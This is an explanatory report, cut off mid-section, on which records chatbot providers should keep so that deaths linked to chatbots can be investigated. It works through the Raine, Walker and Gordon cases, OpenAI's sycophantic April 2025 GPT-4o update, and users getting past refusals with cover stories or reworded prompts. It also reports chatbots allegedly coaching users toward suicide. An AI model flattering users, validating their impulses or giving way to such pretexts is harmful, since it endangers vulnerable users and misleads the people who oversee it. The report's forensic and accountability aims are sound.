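# What AI developers should retain so deaths linked to chatbots can be investigated

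## How chatbot-linked deaths are investigated

A chatbot-linked death is one in which someone's conversations with an AI chatbot, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, may be relevant to how a person died. Usually the person who died was the user, though in some cases the user killed other people. The word "linked" leaves open whether the chatbot contributed to the death. To find out, investigators need evidence from the user's phone or computer, which police can often examine, and from the servers of the company that runs the chatbot (the provider). The evidence on the servers survives only if the provider has kept it.

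As of December 1, 2026, OpenAI faces 33 coordinated lawsuits before Judge Ethan Schulman in San Francisco, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). Several of the 12 cases that opened the proceeding come from living users who allege psychological harm, as the Superior Court of California's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) shows. Other suits concern suicides, including that of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon whose father gives his account in KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*. The Daily Journal's *Parents sue OpenAI, claim ChatGPT encouraged drug use* (2026) covers a suit over a 19-year-old student's fatal overdose. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* covers an October suit by parents who allege that the chatbot planned a reduction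 in their daughter's anti-seizure medication. Seven suits concern the February 2026 school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, according to Michigan Public (2026). The estate of a Connecticut woman killed by her son has also sued, Fortune (2025) reported, as has a woman over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University. OpenAI contests the claims. In San Francisco, it argues that ChatGPT is a service, which would put it outside product liability law. In the Florida State case, it argues that it could not have known about the attack in advance and had no legal duty to alert anyone, as Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports. Nine state governments have also sued, Florida in June and eight more on October 14, mainly alleging that OpenAI made unfounded claims of safety, according to Bernard and Hendrix's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at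 OpenAI* (2026). Character.AI, which makes companion chatbots, had settled by June, according to Stan's *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment* (2026).

### Who investigates, and what they must decide

Lawsuits are the most visible kind of investigation, but a coroner or police officer has often looked into the death first. Each investigator needs to learn different things from the evidence.

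In England and Wales, a coroner holds an inquest, a public inquiry into who died and when, where and how. It does not decide civil or criminal liability. The coroner decides on the balance of probabilities (more likely than not), and the UK Supreme Court held in Maughan (2020) that this standard also applies to a conclusion of suicide. If the evidence falls short, the coroner can record an open conclusion. If a child has died, the coroner can also trigger a data preservation notice, in which the regulator Ofcom tells an online service to keep the child's data. In the United States, practice varies by state. A coroner or a medical examiner (a doctor in a similar office) certifies the medical cause of death and its manner: natural, accident, suicide, homicide or undetermined. They have no single national standard of proof, and the certificate records a professional opinion.

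A civil court decides whether a company must pay damages. US plaintiffs must prove their case by a preponderance of the evidence, which is the same more-likely-than-not test, although California requires "clear and convincing" evidence before a jury may add punitive damages. Plaintiffs must prove much more than what happened in the conversation. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026) describes courts examining a product feature by feature, including its warnings, its default settings and whether a safer design existed. A company can therefore face wide discovery, the compulsory exchange of evidence before trial, into its design decisions and internal testing, even if it eventually wins. Companies dispute that product liability law applies to them. In Garcia, an early wrongful-death suit against Character.AI, the company argued that the First Amendment protects chatbot output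 as speech, that its product is a service, and that the plaintiff had identified no legal duty (reproduced in George Mason University, 2026).

Police decide whether there is a crime to pursue, and a prosecutor who brings charges must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt. In a suspected suicide there may be no crime, and the police mainly gather evidence for the coroner. They are then likely to be the first investigators to read the conversation. The family may wait much longer. The San Francisco Focal reported that, according to Habib's relatives, Lebanese police began examining his devices and left them without information for three months. Civil suits can also allege crimes. *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* counts four in which the plaintiffs allege deliberate aid or encouragement of suicide, one of which also alleges manslaughter. Because these are civil claims,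 the families do not have to meet the criminal standard of proof.

Incident reviewers work out what went wrong and what to change. They may be a provider's own staff, outside experts or a public safety body. They don't have to meet a legal standard of proof, so they can recommend a fix because an explanation is likely, or because it is plausible and the fix is easy to make. They should say how confident they are in each finding. For example, a few borderline scores from a safety system might justify changing a setting the same week, even if they would be poor evidence in a jury trial.

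### What happens between a message and a reply

A chatbot service is a chain of programs, and sometimes people, although to a user it looks like one thing that reads and answers messages. Providers arrange the chain in different ways.

Before the model receives a user's message, the provider's software combines it with other text. This text includes the earlier part of the conversation and the system prompt, which is the set of instructions that the provider or an app maker gives the model before the user's first message. The system prompt may set a tone or tell the model how to handle a crisis. The added text may also include stored memory, which consists of notes about the user carried over from previous chats. The plaintiffs' memorandum filed in the Superior Court of California alleges that ChatGPT's memory "stockpiled intimate personal details" and helped to foster dependency. Because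 of this added text, two people who type the same sentence may give the model different input. A provider can keep a dated copy of each system prompt and a record of what the memory held at the time.

The model then generates a reply. A product can keep its name while the model underneath changes, so investigators need a record of the model version, meaning the exact trained model that produced the reply, and its settings. The provider also stores a conversation log of what the user sent, what the chatbot returned and when. *Woman Dies After ChatGPT Coached Her to Decrease Dose of Medication* (Dupré, 2026) reports that Bowen Wan, the woman in the epilepsy case, was averaging more than 1,500 messages a week with ChatGPT by 2025, all in Chinese characters, a rate of about 78,000 a year. The passages quoted in a complaint are a tiny selection, and in her case a translated one, so a reader needs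 the full log to judge how representative they are.

A safety classifier is a separate program that may score the user's message, the reply, or both for signs of risk, such as self-harm. A high score can trigger a notice about crisis services, a refusal, a switch to another model, or a flag for human attention. The family in Raine v. OpenAI alleges that the company had such tools and did not use them to stop conversations about self-harm, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*. The useful records are the score, the threshold in force that day, and what the system did next.

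Human review is the last step, and most conversations never reach it. When one does, the human review record shows who looked at it, when, what they decided and why. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a very small group that cannot keep up with the disturbing material in millions of messages. Reading more messages would intrude further on other users' privacy. Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats* reports on a proposed class action in which two users allege that OpenAI misled them about privacy while outside companies reviewed conversations without consent.

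If a company has built an app on another provider's model, the records may be split between the two. The app maker may hold the system prompt and the user's account details while the provider holds the classifier scores, so an investigator who writes to only one of them gets only some of the records.

### The inquest into Luca Walker's death

Luca Walker, 16, of Hampshire, England, died on May 4, 2025, and Winchester Coroner's Court held the inquest in March 2026. Particle.news' *Inquest Says Teen Bypassed ChatGPT Safeguards Before Suicide* reports that investigators recovered his phone, found farewell messages to family and friends, and used digital forensics to establish that he had used ChatGPT at about 12:30 a.m., hours before he died. Detective Sergeant Garry Knight told the court that Luca had asked the chatbot about ending his life. Knight said the chatbot pointed Luca toward organizations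 that could help but, after he gave an innocent reason for asking, supplied information it should have withheld.

This was strong evidence for an inquest because it fixed a time, bore directly on what Luca intended, and reached the court without the provider's cooperation being needed. The coroner, Christopher Wilkinson, recorded suicide. pslhub's *Teenager died after asking ChatGPT for ‘most successful’ way* (2026) excerpts a Guardian report in which he remarked that the chatbot seemed to apply some "element of worry" but that this "certainly doesn't stop the conversation". He was concerned about the effect of such software but felt unable to act because its scope was growing so fast. OpenAI says it is updating ChatGPT to detect distress better and direct users to support.

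The phone was much less useful for explaining why the service answered as it did. For example, the model might have written the message encouraging Luca to seek help as part of its reply, or a safety classifier might have triggered a fixed notice. The two can look alike on a screen, but they point to different failures. If the model wrote the message, nothing outside the model may have detected any danger. If a classifier triggered it, the service had detected the risk but the model kept answering. OpenAI's classifier records could show which happened, if the company still had them.

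Other questions are similar. Which model version replied, and is it still in use? Did the system prompt contain a rule for this situation? Did stored memory carry over anything from earlier chats, including any Luca might have deleted from his phone? Did the account record an age, and did the service treat him as a minor? Did any person see the exchange before or after his death? Answers might have helped Wilkinson with his difficulty about scope, because a coroner can address a particular threshold or model version more easily than "AI software".

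The table sets the main questions against the provider's records, with what an investigator could expect to find on a phone alone.

| Investigator's question | Record that answers it | What the user's device is likely to hold |
|---|---|---|
| What did the user and the chatbot write, and when? | Conversation log | Often the same text, unless the user deleted it or used another device |
| Which system produced the reply? | Model version and settings, system prompt, stored memory at that time | At most a product name and some visible memory notes |
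| What did the company's systems detect? | Safety-classifier scores, the thresholds in force, and any automatic action | Only what appeared on screen, such as a crisis-line notice |
| What did anyone do about it? | Human review record, and any record of a warning or referral | Usually nothing |
| Would another design have replied differently? | The preserved model version and its inputs, for re-running the exchange; internal test results | Nothing |

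The last row is the hardest to satisfy. A language model usually picks its words partly at random, so an investigator would have to repeat the exchange many times under each design and compare how often the unsafe reply appears. The model version also matters when comparing cases. When the plaintiffs asked the California court to coordinate the first eight suits, they argued that all eight involved the same product and "even version", which only OpenAI's records can confirm or refute.

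### A chatbot's presence and a chatbot's contribution

Charlotte Leader, a 23-year-old from Bolton in northern England, had been dead for about a year when police found her in August 2025. The last recorded activity on her phone was a series of messages to ChatGPT on July 30, 2024, asking for help, according to Particle.news' *Coroner Leaves Cause Unresolved in Bolton Woman's Death*. Police found no clear sign that she meant to end her life and no evidence of drugs. A pathologist could not determine the cause of death, and the coroner recorded an open conclusion. The messages mostly help to date her death, and nothing in the evidence shows that the chatbot had any part in it.

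The law asks for more than presence. In an English inquest the usual test is whether something contributed to the death more than minimally, on the balance of probabilities. A California jury asks whether the defendant's conduct was a "substantial factor" in the harm, which need not mean the only one. Coroners sometimes record a weaker connection: in July 2026 one found that failings by police, a council and a housing trust had "possibly contributed" to the killing of a 14-year-old in 2017, as Leigh Day's *Inquest into death of 14-year-old boy shot dead in London gang violence* (2026) reports. (The nine-year gap is worth noticing for anyone deciding how long to keep records.)

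A company's product can meet these tests without being the only cause of a death. A London coroner found in March 2026 that gambling had worsened the distress that led a 19-year-old student, Arthur Soames, to take his own life, and that the operator had not identified the risk to him. Mental health services had not identified an increased risk either, according to Leigh Day's *Inquest into death of 19-year-old student Arthur Soames* (2026). Chatbot cases will probably also involve several causes. Luca Walker's inquest heard about a "bully or be bullied" culture at his former school as well as about ChatGPT. In litigation, the parties fight over evidence of other causes. Law360's *Social Media Cos., Teens Spar Over Evidence Ahead Of Trials* reports a dispute in the California social media trials over whether jurors should hear about alleged violence in the plaintiffs' homes.

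Dated records are some of the best evidence for separating these causes, and they can support either side. The Habib complaint alleges that ChatGPT introduced dark philosophical ideas "unprompted", and Mathias's father counts 32 uses of two words across three sessions. The full log would show whether the chatbot raised the subject first, which would strengthen the family's case, or whether Mathias had been bringing in such ideas from his reading for weeks, which would weaken it. A log might also show that a user had settled on a plan before mentioning it to the chatbot, or that the service gave crisis information and ended the conversation each time.

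Records can also help establish what a company knew. OpenAI's defense in the Florida State case is that it could not have known what the shooter planned. This is partly a factual claim, which investigators can test against the company's own records. Classifier logs with no alerts would support it, but would also raise the question of why the classifier missed the signs. In the Tumbler Ridge suits, the families rely on a record that does exist. They allege that OpenAI had flagged the shooter's account for "gun violence activity and planning" and failed to tell the authorities. The human review record is central there because it should show what the reviewer saw and why nobody called the police. This would help investigators distinguish a documented, reasonable judgment that turned out wrong from a failure to open the flag at all.

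Deleting the conversation itself does not seem to make a company legally safer, though its lawyer might think so. The most damaging passages are often already on the dead person's phone and will reach the court from there, while deleting the provider's copy removes the surrounding material, including evidence of anything the company did right. There is a stronger legal case for deleting internal flags and review notes, which are not on the phone and may be the most damaging documents in the case. A provider that deletes those may escape some liability, but the coroner, the family and the provider's own safety staff then lose their only means of finding out whether anyone could have intervened.

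## Keeping the conversation

The conversation log is usually the first record anyone asks for. It tends to exist in several partial copies, such as the messages a family finds on a phone, the excerpts lawyers quote in a complaint, and the version the provider holds. The lawsuit over Adam Raine's death shows the problems that arise when people argue from partial copies.

### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide on April 11, 2025. His parents, Matthew and Maria, searched his devices afterward and found his conversations with ChatGPT. They sued OpenAI in San Francisco on August 26. Their *First Amended Complaint* alleges that Adam began using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024 and that it became his closest confidant within months. The complaint also alleges that ChatGPT discussed suicide methods with him, encouraged him to keep his thoughts from his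 mother, and offered to help him write a farewell letter.

In its answer, filed on November 25, OpenAI argued that a "full reading of his chat history" shows that ChatGPT did not cause Adam Raine's death (Insurance Journal, 2025). The company said the chatbot had directed Adam to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times, and that he had told it about suicidal thoughts that began several years before he first used it. According to the filing, as summarized in MLex's *OpenAI answers US chatbot safety complaint from family of Adam Raine* (2025), he also told ChatGPT that he had repeatedly reached out to people, including ones he trusted.

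The two sides seem to disagree more about what the chats mean than about what they contain. The parents accept that ChatGPT offered crisis resources, though they call these "perfunctory". Matthew Raine saw helpline messages "again and again" when he read the chats, according to a news report reproduced in the AI Incident Database. The amended complaint even quotes Adam saying his suicidal thoughts began at about age 11. OpenAI's *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) objects that the original complaint used "selective portions" of the chats that need more context, but it does not call the quotations false.

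The amended complaint gives some support to that objection. The parents' lawyers replace an entire reply with "[Initially resists, providing crisis resources]", then quote at length from the next reply, which came after Adam said he was building a character. A reader can't tell whether the missing reply was a phone number or several paragraphs urging him to call someone. The lawyers also quote one of ChatGPT's last replies twice. In the introduction, a sentence from it ends with a full stop, but 15 pages later the same sentence continues into a qualification. The introduction also places an exchange about the farewell letter five days before Adam's death, while the detailed account places what appears to be the same exchange in the early hours of April 10, the day before he died.

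OpenAI's figure is also selective, because a total doesn't show when the referrals occurred. The parents allege that traffic eventually passed 650 messages a day. A hundred referrals spread over seven months would mean something different from a hundred in the final week, or from a hundred that each came just before the chatbot answered the dangerous question anyway. The Washington Post counted 74 warnings against suicide in account data from the family's lawyers, according to The Free Press Journal's *Here's What A Teen Spoke To ChatGPT*. Both totals may be right, since a suggestion to talk to a parent could count as a referral but not as a warning. The parents also allege that ChatGPT mentioned suicide 1,275 times and that Adam mentioned it 213 times. Some of those 1,275 mentions may be the same referrals that OpenAI counts in its defense, because a reply that names a suicide helpline also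 mentions suicide.

With a complete log in the right order, two people using the same counting rule should reach the same total. They could also date the exchange about the letter and see whether a referral came before or after each passage in the complaint, and what the chatbot wrote next. They could check whether ChatGPT was the first to suggest treating the questions as fiction, as the parents allege.

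The log would still not show whether Adam read the helpline messages or had learned to skip them, or what he would have done without ChatGPT. It proves that he wrote about reaching out to people, but only those people can say whether he did and how they responded. Under California's substantial-factor test, jurors could accept that Adam had been suicidal for years and still find for his parents, or accept every quotation in the complaint and decide that the chatbot made no real difference.

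The public can't yet make these comparisons in full because OpenAI filed the transcripts under seal. In a December 2025 update to its statement, OpenAI said the family had chosen to keep only part of them sealed and that the court would make the final decision. Judge Stephen Murphy ordered Raine coordinated with other suits on January 30, 2026, according to the Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026), which counts 13 cases. MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026) counts 12 and adds that Murphy paused them until a trial judge took over. Raine is now one of the 33 suits before Judge Schulman. On December 1, 2026, The San Francisco Focal still described the product-or-service question as central to the litigation, so no jury has weighed the two readings of Adam's chats. The suits share discovery,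 and a ruling on what OpenAI must produce in one could affect the others.

### What the log should contain

A provider might prefer to keep, or hand over, only the chats that look relevant. In a copyright case, OpenAI offered the plaintiffs a sample of 20 million ChatGPT logs, then proposed in October 2025 to run keyword searches and produce only the conversations that involved the plaintiffs' works. Magistrate Judge Ona Wang rejected this, and District Judge Sidney Stein affirmed her decision, according to the National Law Review. Wang reasoned that chats without the plaintiffs' works were still relevant to OpenAI's fair use defense. OpenAI (2025) had objected to the order, and its privacy argument was serious, because the sample contained the chats of many people who had nothing to do with the dispute.

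In a death investigation, the reasons for keeping complete conversations are stronger and the intrusion on privacy is less, since investigators need only one person's account. A keyword search for "suicide" would miss euphemisms, late-night homework chats that show someone wasn't sleeping, and weeks of ordinary use that might weaken a claim that the person depended on the chatbot. The table lists what the provider should store for each conversation.

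| Field | What an investigator loses without it |
|---|---|
| Full thread, with every message numbered in order | The sequence of events, and any means of judging whether an excerpt is typical |
| Timestamps with time zone | The link to phone records, witnesses and medical evidence |
| Attachments and images | The meaning of any message that refers to them |
| Voice audio or transcript | The content of spoken sessions; with a transcript alone, tone and misheard words |
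| Edited messages and regenerated replies | Earlier attempts, including attempts to get past a refusal |
| Stored memories inserted into the prompt | What the model had in front of it about the user |
| Tool calls and search results | Whether a detail came from the model or from a web page it retrieved |
| Interface warnings shown | Whether the user saw a crisis notice, and its wording |
| Account settings, including declared age and parental controls | Whether the service treated the user as a minor, and whether a parent could have received an alert |

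Time zones are easy to get wrong. Many servers record Coordinated Universal Time (UTC), which is an hour behind British summer time, so Luca Walker's exchange at about 12:30 a.m. would be logged as about 11:30 p.m. the previous day. UTC is seven hours ahead of California during daylight saving time, so a message sent there on the evening of April 10 would be dated April 11. The simplest fix is to store UTC together with the user's local offset when each message is sent.

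Providers should keep the images users send, because people write less when they can send a picture. The Raines allege that Adam sent ChatGPT a photograph of an injury and asked, "should I get this checked out". If the provider had kept only the text, nobody could judge whether the reply took the injury seriously enough. Such photographs are among the most private things a provider can hold, especially when the user is a child, so far fewer staff should be able to open them than can read the text. Voice recordings raise a similar privacy problem and may also capture other people in the room. Transcripts are less intrusive, but the software that usually produces them can mishear, so the provider should record in the log how it made each one.

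A simple log is most likely to lose a user's edits. Many chat apps let a user reword an earlier message and get a new reply, then show only the latest version. If the chatbot refuses the first nine wordings of a question and answers the tenth, a log of the visible thread would show one question and one answer, making the service look careless and the user's request look casual. The provider can keep all ten attempts by storing the conversation as a tree in which each message points to the one it followed.

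Stored memory changes over time, so the provider needs to keep the memory text it inserted on each turn as well as the current notes. The Raines allege that ChatGPT's memory, which was on by default, recorded that Adam was 16 and that he called the chatbot his "primary lifeline". An account could list a different age, and an investigator who saw only that age might conclude that the service had no reason to think the user was a minor.

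Settings need a dated history for the same reason. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) notes that the company introduced parental controls in September 2025, which was five months after Adam died. A log that stored only the current value, "off", could lead an investigator to think his parents had declined a feature that did not yet exist.

Interface warnings often appear outside the thread, for example in a banner above the text box. If the provider does not log them, neither side can count them among the times the service pointed a user to help. The log should also distinguish notices the server sent from those the app reported displaying, since the app can crash or lose its connection before a notice appears.

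### Deleted and temporary chats

After a user deletes a chat, it may remain on the provider's servers for a while, and that may be the only copy. In the copyright litigation, the news organizations asked the court to keep an order that stopped OpenAI from erasing users' temporary and deleted chats, as Ars Technica reported. They also wanted to know whether OpenAI could recover logs it had already deleted. An order that broad affects everyone who deleted a chat, including people who were discussing an illness or an abusive partner, whereas after a death the provider needs to freeze only one account.

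When a chat is deleted, the provider could keep a small record of its start and end times, the number of messages, when it was deleted, and whether the user, an automatic schedule or a member of staff deleted it. Without that record, an investigator could not tell from the log whether a three-hour gap on the user's last night was a deleted chat or time spent asleep. The record is still personal data, because times alone can reveal a good deal about someone's life, so the provider should not keep it forever either.

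A deletion record shows when a chat was deleted but not why, so investigators should be careful about what they infer from it. The deletion could be part of preparing for death, but people also delete chats because they are embarrassed, share a tablet or like a tidy list. Memory notes drawn from a deleted chat may survive if the provider stores them separately, and they are sometimes the only indication of what the chat was about.

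Temporary chats are harder to recover because the user has chosen not to leave a history. The phone may hold nothing except a screenshot, and the server copy may last only a short time. A provider could also store these chats without any link to the account, which protects users but means that nobody can find the right chat after a death. However, people who believe that a private mode is private may ask for help they would not otherwise seek, and a provider that secretly kept everything would betray them. A reasonable compromise is to delete these chats on the advertised schedule, keep them linked to the account until then, and tell users about both. Investigators could then obtain a chat, but only if they requested it before it was deleted.

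### Hidden reasoning and split records

Some models write out intermediate steps before they reply, and the user usually sees only a summary of them or nothing. This hidden reasoning could help an investigator, for example by showing that the model detected a risk of self-harm and then accepted the user's claim to be writing a novel. Providers have commercial reasons to hide it, since competitors could use it to train their own models, but they can still store it with the reply and disclose it under restrictions. They should keep the original text because a summary, which a second model may have written, can leave out the important step.

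Hidden reasoning is weaker evidence than it looks, because a model's written steps do not always match the process that produced its answer. A log with no mention of danger does not prove that the model failed to detect any. An investigator should treat a worrying passage as a reason to run tests on that model, not as proof of why it gave its answer.

Records can be harder to find when they are split between an app maker and a model provider. The provider may see only the app maker's business account, not the name of the person typing, so if a coroner asks for records under the dead person's name, the provider may truthfully answer that it has none. The two companies' records of the same conversation can also differ. The app may cut old messages to save space, so the model never receives a warning sign from the previous week, or it may replace an unsafe reply before the user sees it.

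The model provider and the app maker each hold half of the record, and they need a shared request number to match the halves. The provider attaches a unique number to each reply, and the app maker stores it beside the message so that either company can find the other's record. Their contract should require each to preserve its half when the other reports a death. Some providers let business customers arrange for the provider not to store conversations. The app maker then needs to keep both the text it sent and the reply it received, because the provider will have no copy.

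### Showing that a log is genuine

Both sides in a lawsuit may have had a motive and an opportunity to alter their copy of a log. A provider can use a cryptographic hash to show that its copy is unaltered. A hash is a short fingerprint that a program calculates from data. The same data always gives the same fingerprint, and changing one character gives a very different one. In a hash chain, the program calculates each message's fingerprint from the message and the previous fingerprint, so each fingerprint depends on the whole conversation up to that point.

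In a toy version that can be checked by hand, each letter counts as its place in the alphabet, from A = 1 to Z = 26, and a message's total is the sum of its letters. Each new fingerprint is the previous one multiplied by 3, plus the new message's total, keeping only the last three digits. The chain starts from zero. Suppose a log has four messages with totals of 87, 118, 142 and 99. The second is a chatbot reply, "Tell me more". After the user's death, someone at the company changes it to "Call a helpline", which has a total of 110.

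| Message | Original calculation | Original fingerprint | Calculation after the change | New fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 × 0 + 87 | 087 | 3 × 0 + 87 | 087 |
| 2 (altered) | 3 × 87 + 118 | 379 | 3 × 87 + 110 | 371 |
| 3 | 3 × 379 + 142 = 1,279 | 279 | 3 × 371 + 142 = 1,255 | 255 |
| 4 | 3 × 279 + 99 | 936 | 3 × 255 + 99 | 864 |

The fingerprints of the third and fourth messages changed even though nobody had altered those messages. If the company had given the coroner the final value, 936, before the alteration, the altered log would not match it. Anyone could get around this simplified check by substituting another reply with a letter total of 118. Real systems use functions such as SHA-256, whose fingerprints are 64 characters long, and nobody has publicly shown a practical way to find a second message with the same fingerprint.

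The chain of fingerprints can't reveal tampering if only the company holds it, because someone who alters a message can recalculate every later fingerprint. An outsider has to hold the final fingerprint and the number of messages. A fingerprint calculated after a death also can't reveal changes made before the calculation. A provider could instead build the chain as messages arrive and send an independent timestamping service one combined fingerprint each day, covering all its logs. The service would learn nothing about what anyone wrote.

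Hash chains can also work when material is sealed or redacted, which matters in a case like Raine. The program calculates a separate fingerprint for each message and then chains the fingerprints. A reader who isn't allowed to see message 40 receives its fingerprint instead and can still check the rest of the log. The program needs to mix a secret random number into each message's fingerprint, or someone could recover a short message such as "yes" by guessing.

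None of this proves that the log was complete when the program fingerprinted it. Access records help establish that by listing who opened, copied, changed or exported the log, and when. They are more convincing if the staff who can edit conversations can't edit the access records. They also protect the dead person's privacy, since they would expose an employee who read the chats out of curiosity.

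The remaining check is to compare the provider's copy with one from outside. A forensic copy of the phone is the most independent, although it may hold only part of the thread. Screenshots are useful for a few messages. An account export, which a user or family can download, is less independent because it comes from the provider's servers, but one made before the dispute is still valuable as a record of what those servers held on that date. Examiners should match the copies message by message and look for innocent explanations for any differences, such as time zones, edited messages or a reply that never finished loading, before they suspect tampering. If a message is on the phone but missing from the provider's log, and no deletion record accounts for it, the provider should explain why.

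## Keeping the model version and its settings

Even a complete, genuine log usually identifies the chatbot only by a product name, such as "GPT-4o". That name can refer to different models on different days, or to two models on the same day. Without a record of the model version, investigators can't tell whether the company's safety tests covered the model the person used.

### One name, several models

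One model name can refer to several versions that behave differently. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) reports that the company released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in the year after the model's May 2024 launch, all under the same name. The April 2025 update made GPT-4o noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse. OpenAI acknowledged that this raised safety concerns, including about mental health and emotional reliance.

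The company began the rollout on Thursday, April 24, and finished it the next day. Late on Sunday, staff changed the system prompt to reduce the flattery, and on Monday they began restoring the previous model, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in a post that free users had regained the old model overnight and that paying users would get it later on April 29 (The Decoder, 2025).

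| Date in 2025 | What a ChatGPT user of GPT-4o got |
|---|---|
| Before April 24 | The earlier model, or the new one for a small test group |
| April 24–25 | Either model, depending on how far the rollout had gone |
| April 25 to late April 27 | The new model with its original system prompt |
| Late April 27 to April 28 | The new model with a changed system prompt |
| April 28–29 | Either model, with free users returning to the earlier one first |
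| From April 30 | The earlier model, possibly with a revised system prompt |

The last row is uncertain because *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first post about the rollback, listed further work on system prompts among its next steps. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time. Few of them could have known which row applied to them, because OpenAI did not announce the update proactively and later admitted that its release notes lacked detail.

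Two of the deaths already described occurred close to these dates. Adam Raine died 13 days before the rollout began, so he could have used the April update only if his account was in the test group. Luca Walker died on May 4, five days after the rollback. If he was using GPT-4o, his last conversation was presumably with the earlier model, but any chats from late April may have been with the more sycophantic one.

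A router is a program that picks which of several models will answer, so the model can change from one message to the next. It might choose a cheap model for a simple question and a slower, more careful one when a user seems distressed. The product name on the screen covers the whole group, and the model a user selected at the start of a chat may not have written every reply. The provider therefore has to record which model wrote each reply.

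### Austin Gordon and the return of GPT-4o

Austin Gordon, a 40-year-old from Colorado, died by suicide in the fall of 2025, and police found his body on November 2. His mother, Stephanie Gray, sued OpenAI and Altman in Los Angeles in January 2026. Her case is one of the first 12 in the San Francisco proceeding, according to the Superior Court of California's coordination order.

The complaint specifically blames GPT-4o. Futurism's *ChatGPT Killed a Man After OpenAI Brought Back “Inherently Dangerous” GPT-4o, Lawsuit Claims* (2026) reports that the complaint alleges Gordon's relationship with ChatGPT seemed healthy until OpenAI introduced that model, and that he then came to treat the chatbot as a confidant. On August 7, 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5 and announced that it was retiring its older models immediately. Users attached to GPT-4o protested, and the company soon brought it back. On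 August 12, Gordon wrote "Hey, it's the old model Juniper!", using his name for the chatbot.

On October 8, Gordon began a chat that ran to 289 pages. The complaint alleges that in it ChatGPT romanticized death and coached him toward suicide. Futurism read the whole chat and found that ChatGPT mentioned a suicide hotline only once. Gordon left notes asking his family and friends to read it. In a statement to CBS News, OpenAI called his death a "very tragic situation" (*ChatGPT served as "suicide coach" in man's death, lawsuit alleges*). The company said it was reviewing the filings and had continued to improve how ChatGPT recognizes distress and guides people toward real-world support.

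Gray's argument depends on what OpenAI brought back. If it restored the same model with the same system prompt and safeguards, her lawyers can point to a product the company had withdrawn and then chose to offer again. If it added safeguards in August, or updated the model again before October, both sides would have to argue a different case. OpenAI's version records could show what it restored and whether GPT-4o wrote every reply in the 289 pages.

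The chat is poor evidence of which model Gordon was using. He may have recognized the model from a menu or only from its tone. ChatGPT's claim to have "felt the break" while it was away is even weaker evidence, because a model keeps no record of the days it was offline. Press reports don't settle the matter either. CBS News calls the model "ChatGPT 4", although GPT-4 and GPT-4o are different models. Courthouse News' *Mother says ChatGPT used son’s favorite book to encourage his suicide* refers to "model 4o" and explains that it remained available after GPT-5 became the default. A lawyer who copied the wrong name into a records request could receive the wrong model's test results.

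Version records would also help explain a change described in 404 Media's *'Tell Everyone'*. On Valentine's Day 2024, before GPT-4o existed, Gordon told ChatGPT that he loved it, to see how it would reply. It wrote, "I appreciate you too." By 2025, it answered the same sentiment with "I love you too." The new model is an obvious explanation, but by then the chatbot may also have stored memories of Gordon, and the two had pet names for each other. To separate these causes, someone would need to send the same message to both models, with and without the memories, which is possible only if OpenAI has kept both models.

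### What each reply should point to

For each reply, the provider should be able to look up six things.

| Item | What it records | What investigators could get wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Model identifier | The exact trained model, down to the individual update | They test a later model that has the same name |
| System prompt version | The full text of the instructions in force | They blame the model for a change in its instructions |
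| Sampling settings | The temperature (how readily the model picks less likely words), any length limit and the random seed | They rerun the exchange with too much or too little randomness |
| Routing decision | The models available, the one chosen and the reason | They miss that a more careful model was available |
| Experiment group | Any test the account was in, and which variant it received | They assume that everyone had the same version |
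| Safety configuration | The classifier versions, thresholds and automatic rules in force | They mistake a disabled filter for one that failed |

Keeping this information takes little storage because thousands or millions of replies share the same settings. The provider can keep one copy of each version and give each reply a short identifier that points to it. Suppose a service sends a billion replies a day and its system prompt takes up 10 kilobytes. Copying the prompt into every log entry would use 10 terabytes a day, while a 32-byte identifier in each entry would use 32 gigabytes, about a 300th as much. For a user as active as Bowen Wan, with roughly 78,000 messages a year, the identifiers would take up about 2.5 megabytes a year, about the size of a phone photo.

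*Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) notes that OpenAI already warns software developers that identical requests may produce slightly different outputs over time, and that it offers a seed setting and a "system_fingerprint" field to help them track changes. Such a fingerprint can show that something changed between two replies, but an investigator also needs a stored record of what changed.

The scheme works only if nobody edits the shared copies. When staff fix a typo in a system prompt, they should save a new version with a new identifier and keep the old one unchanged. The identifier can be a SHA-256 hash of the stored version, so that after any later edit the hash would no longer match. The provider also has to keep each shared copy for at least as long as any log that points to it. Keeping these copies rarely raises privacy problems, since a system prompt or a list of thresholds contains nobody's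 messages. The routing decision and experiment group are more sensitive because they are tied to one person's account, and the provider should delete them along with the log.

### How much of the system to preserve

An identifier is of limited use if the model it refers to no longer exists. Providers can preserve a retired model at three levels, each of which costs more than the one before but lets investigators answer more questions.

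The cheapest option is to keep a written description of the model with its test results. This takes up almost no space, would be of little use to a thief, and reveals few trade secrets once the company redacts the details of its training methods. However, the results cover only what the company thought to test. OpenAI's file on the April update would have looked reassuring, because offline evaluations were generally good, users in the trial seemed to like the model, and the company had no deployment test for sycophancy. The main warning came from expert testers who thought the model's behavior "felt" slightly off. A provider should keep informal comments like these with the scores.

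The next level is a frozen model that someone can run, which means keeping the weights (the numbers that training produces) and the software that runs them. A trillion weights at two bytes each take up two terabytes, which fits on one ordinary hard drive. Running the model costs much more than storing it because it requires specialized chips and staff who can get old software working, but the provider pays for that only when there is something to investigate.

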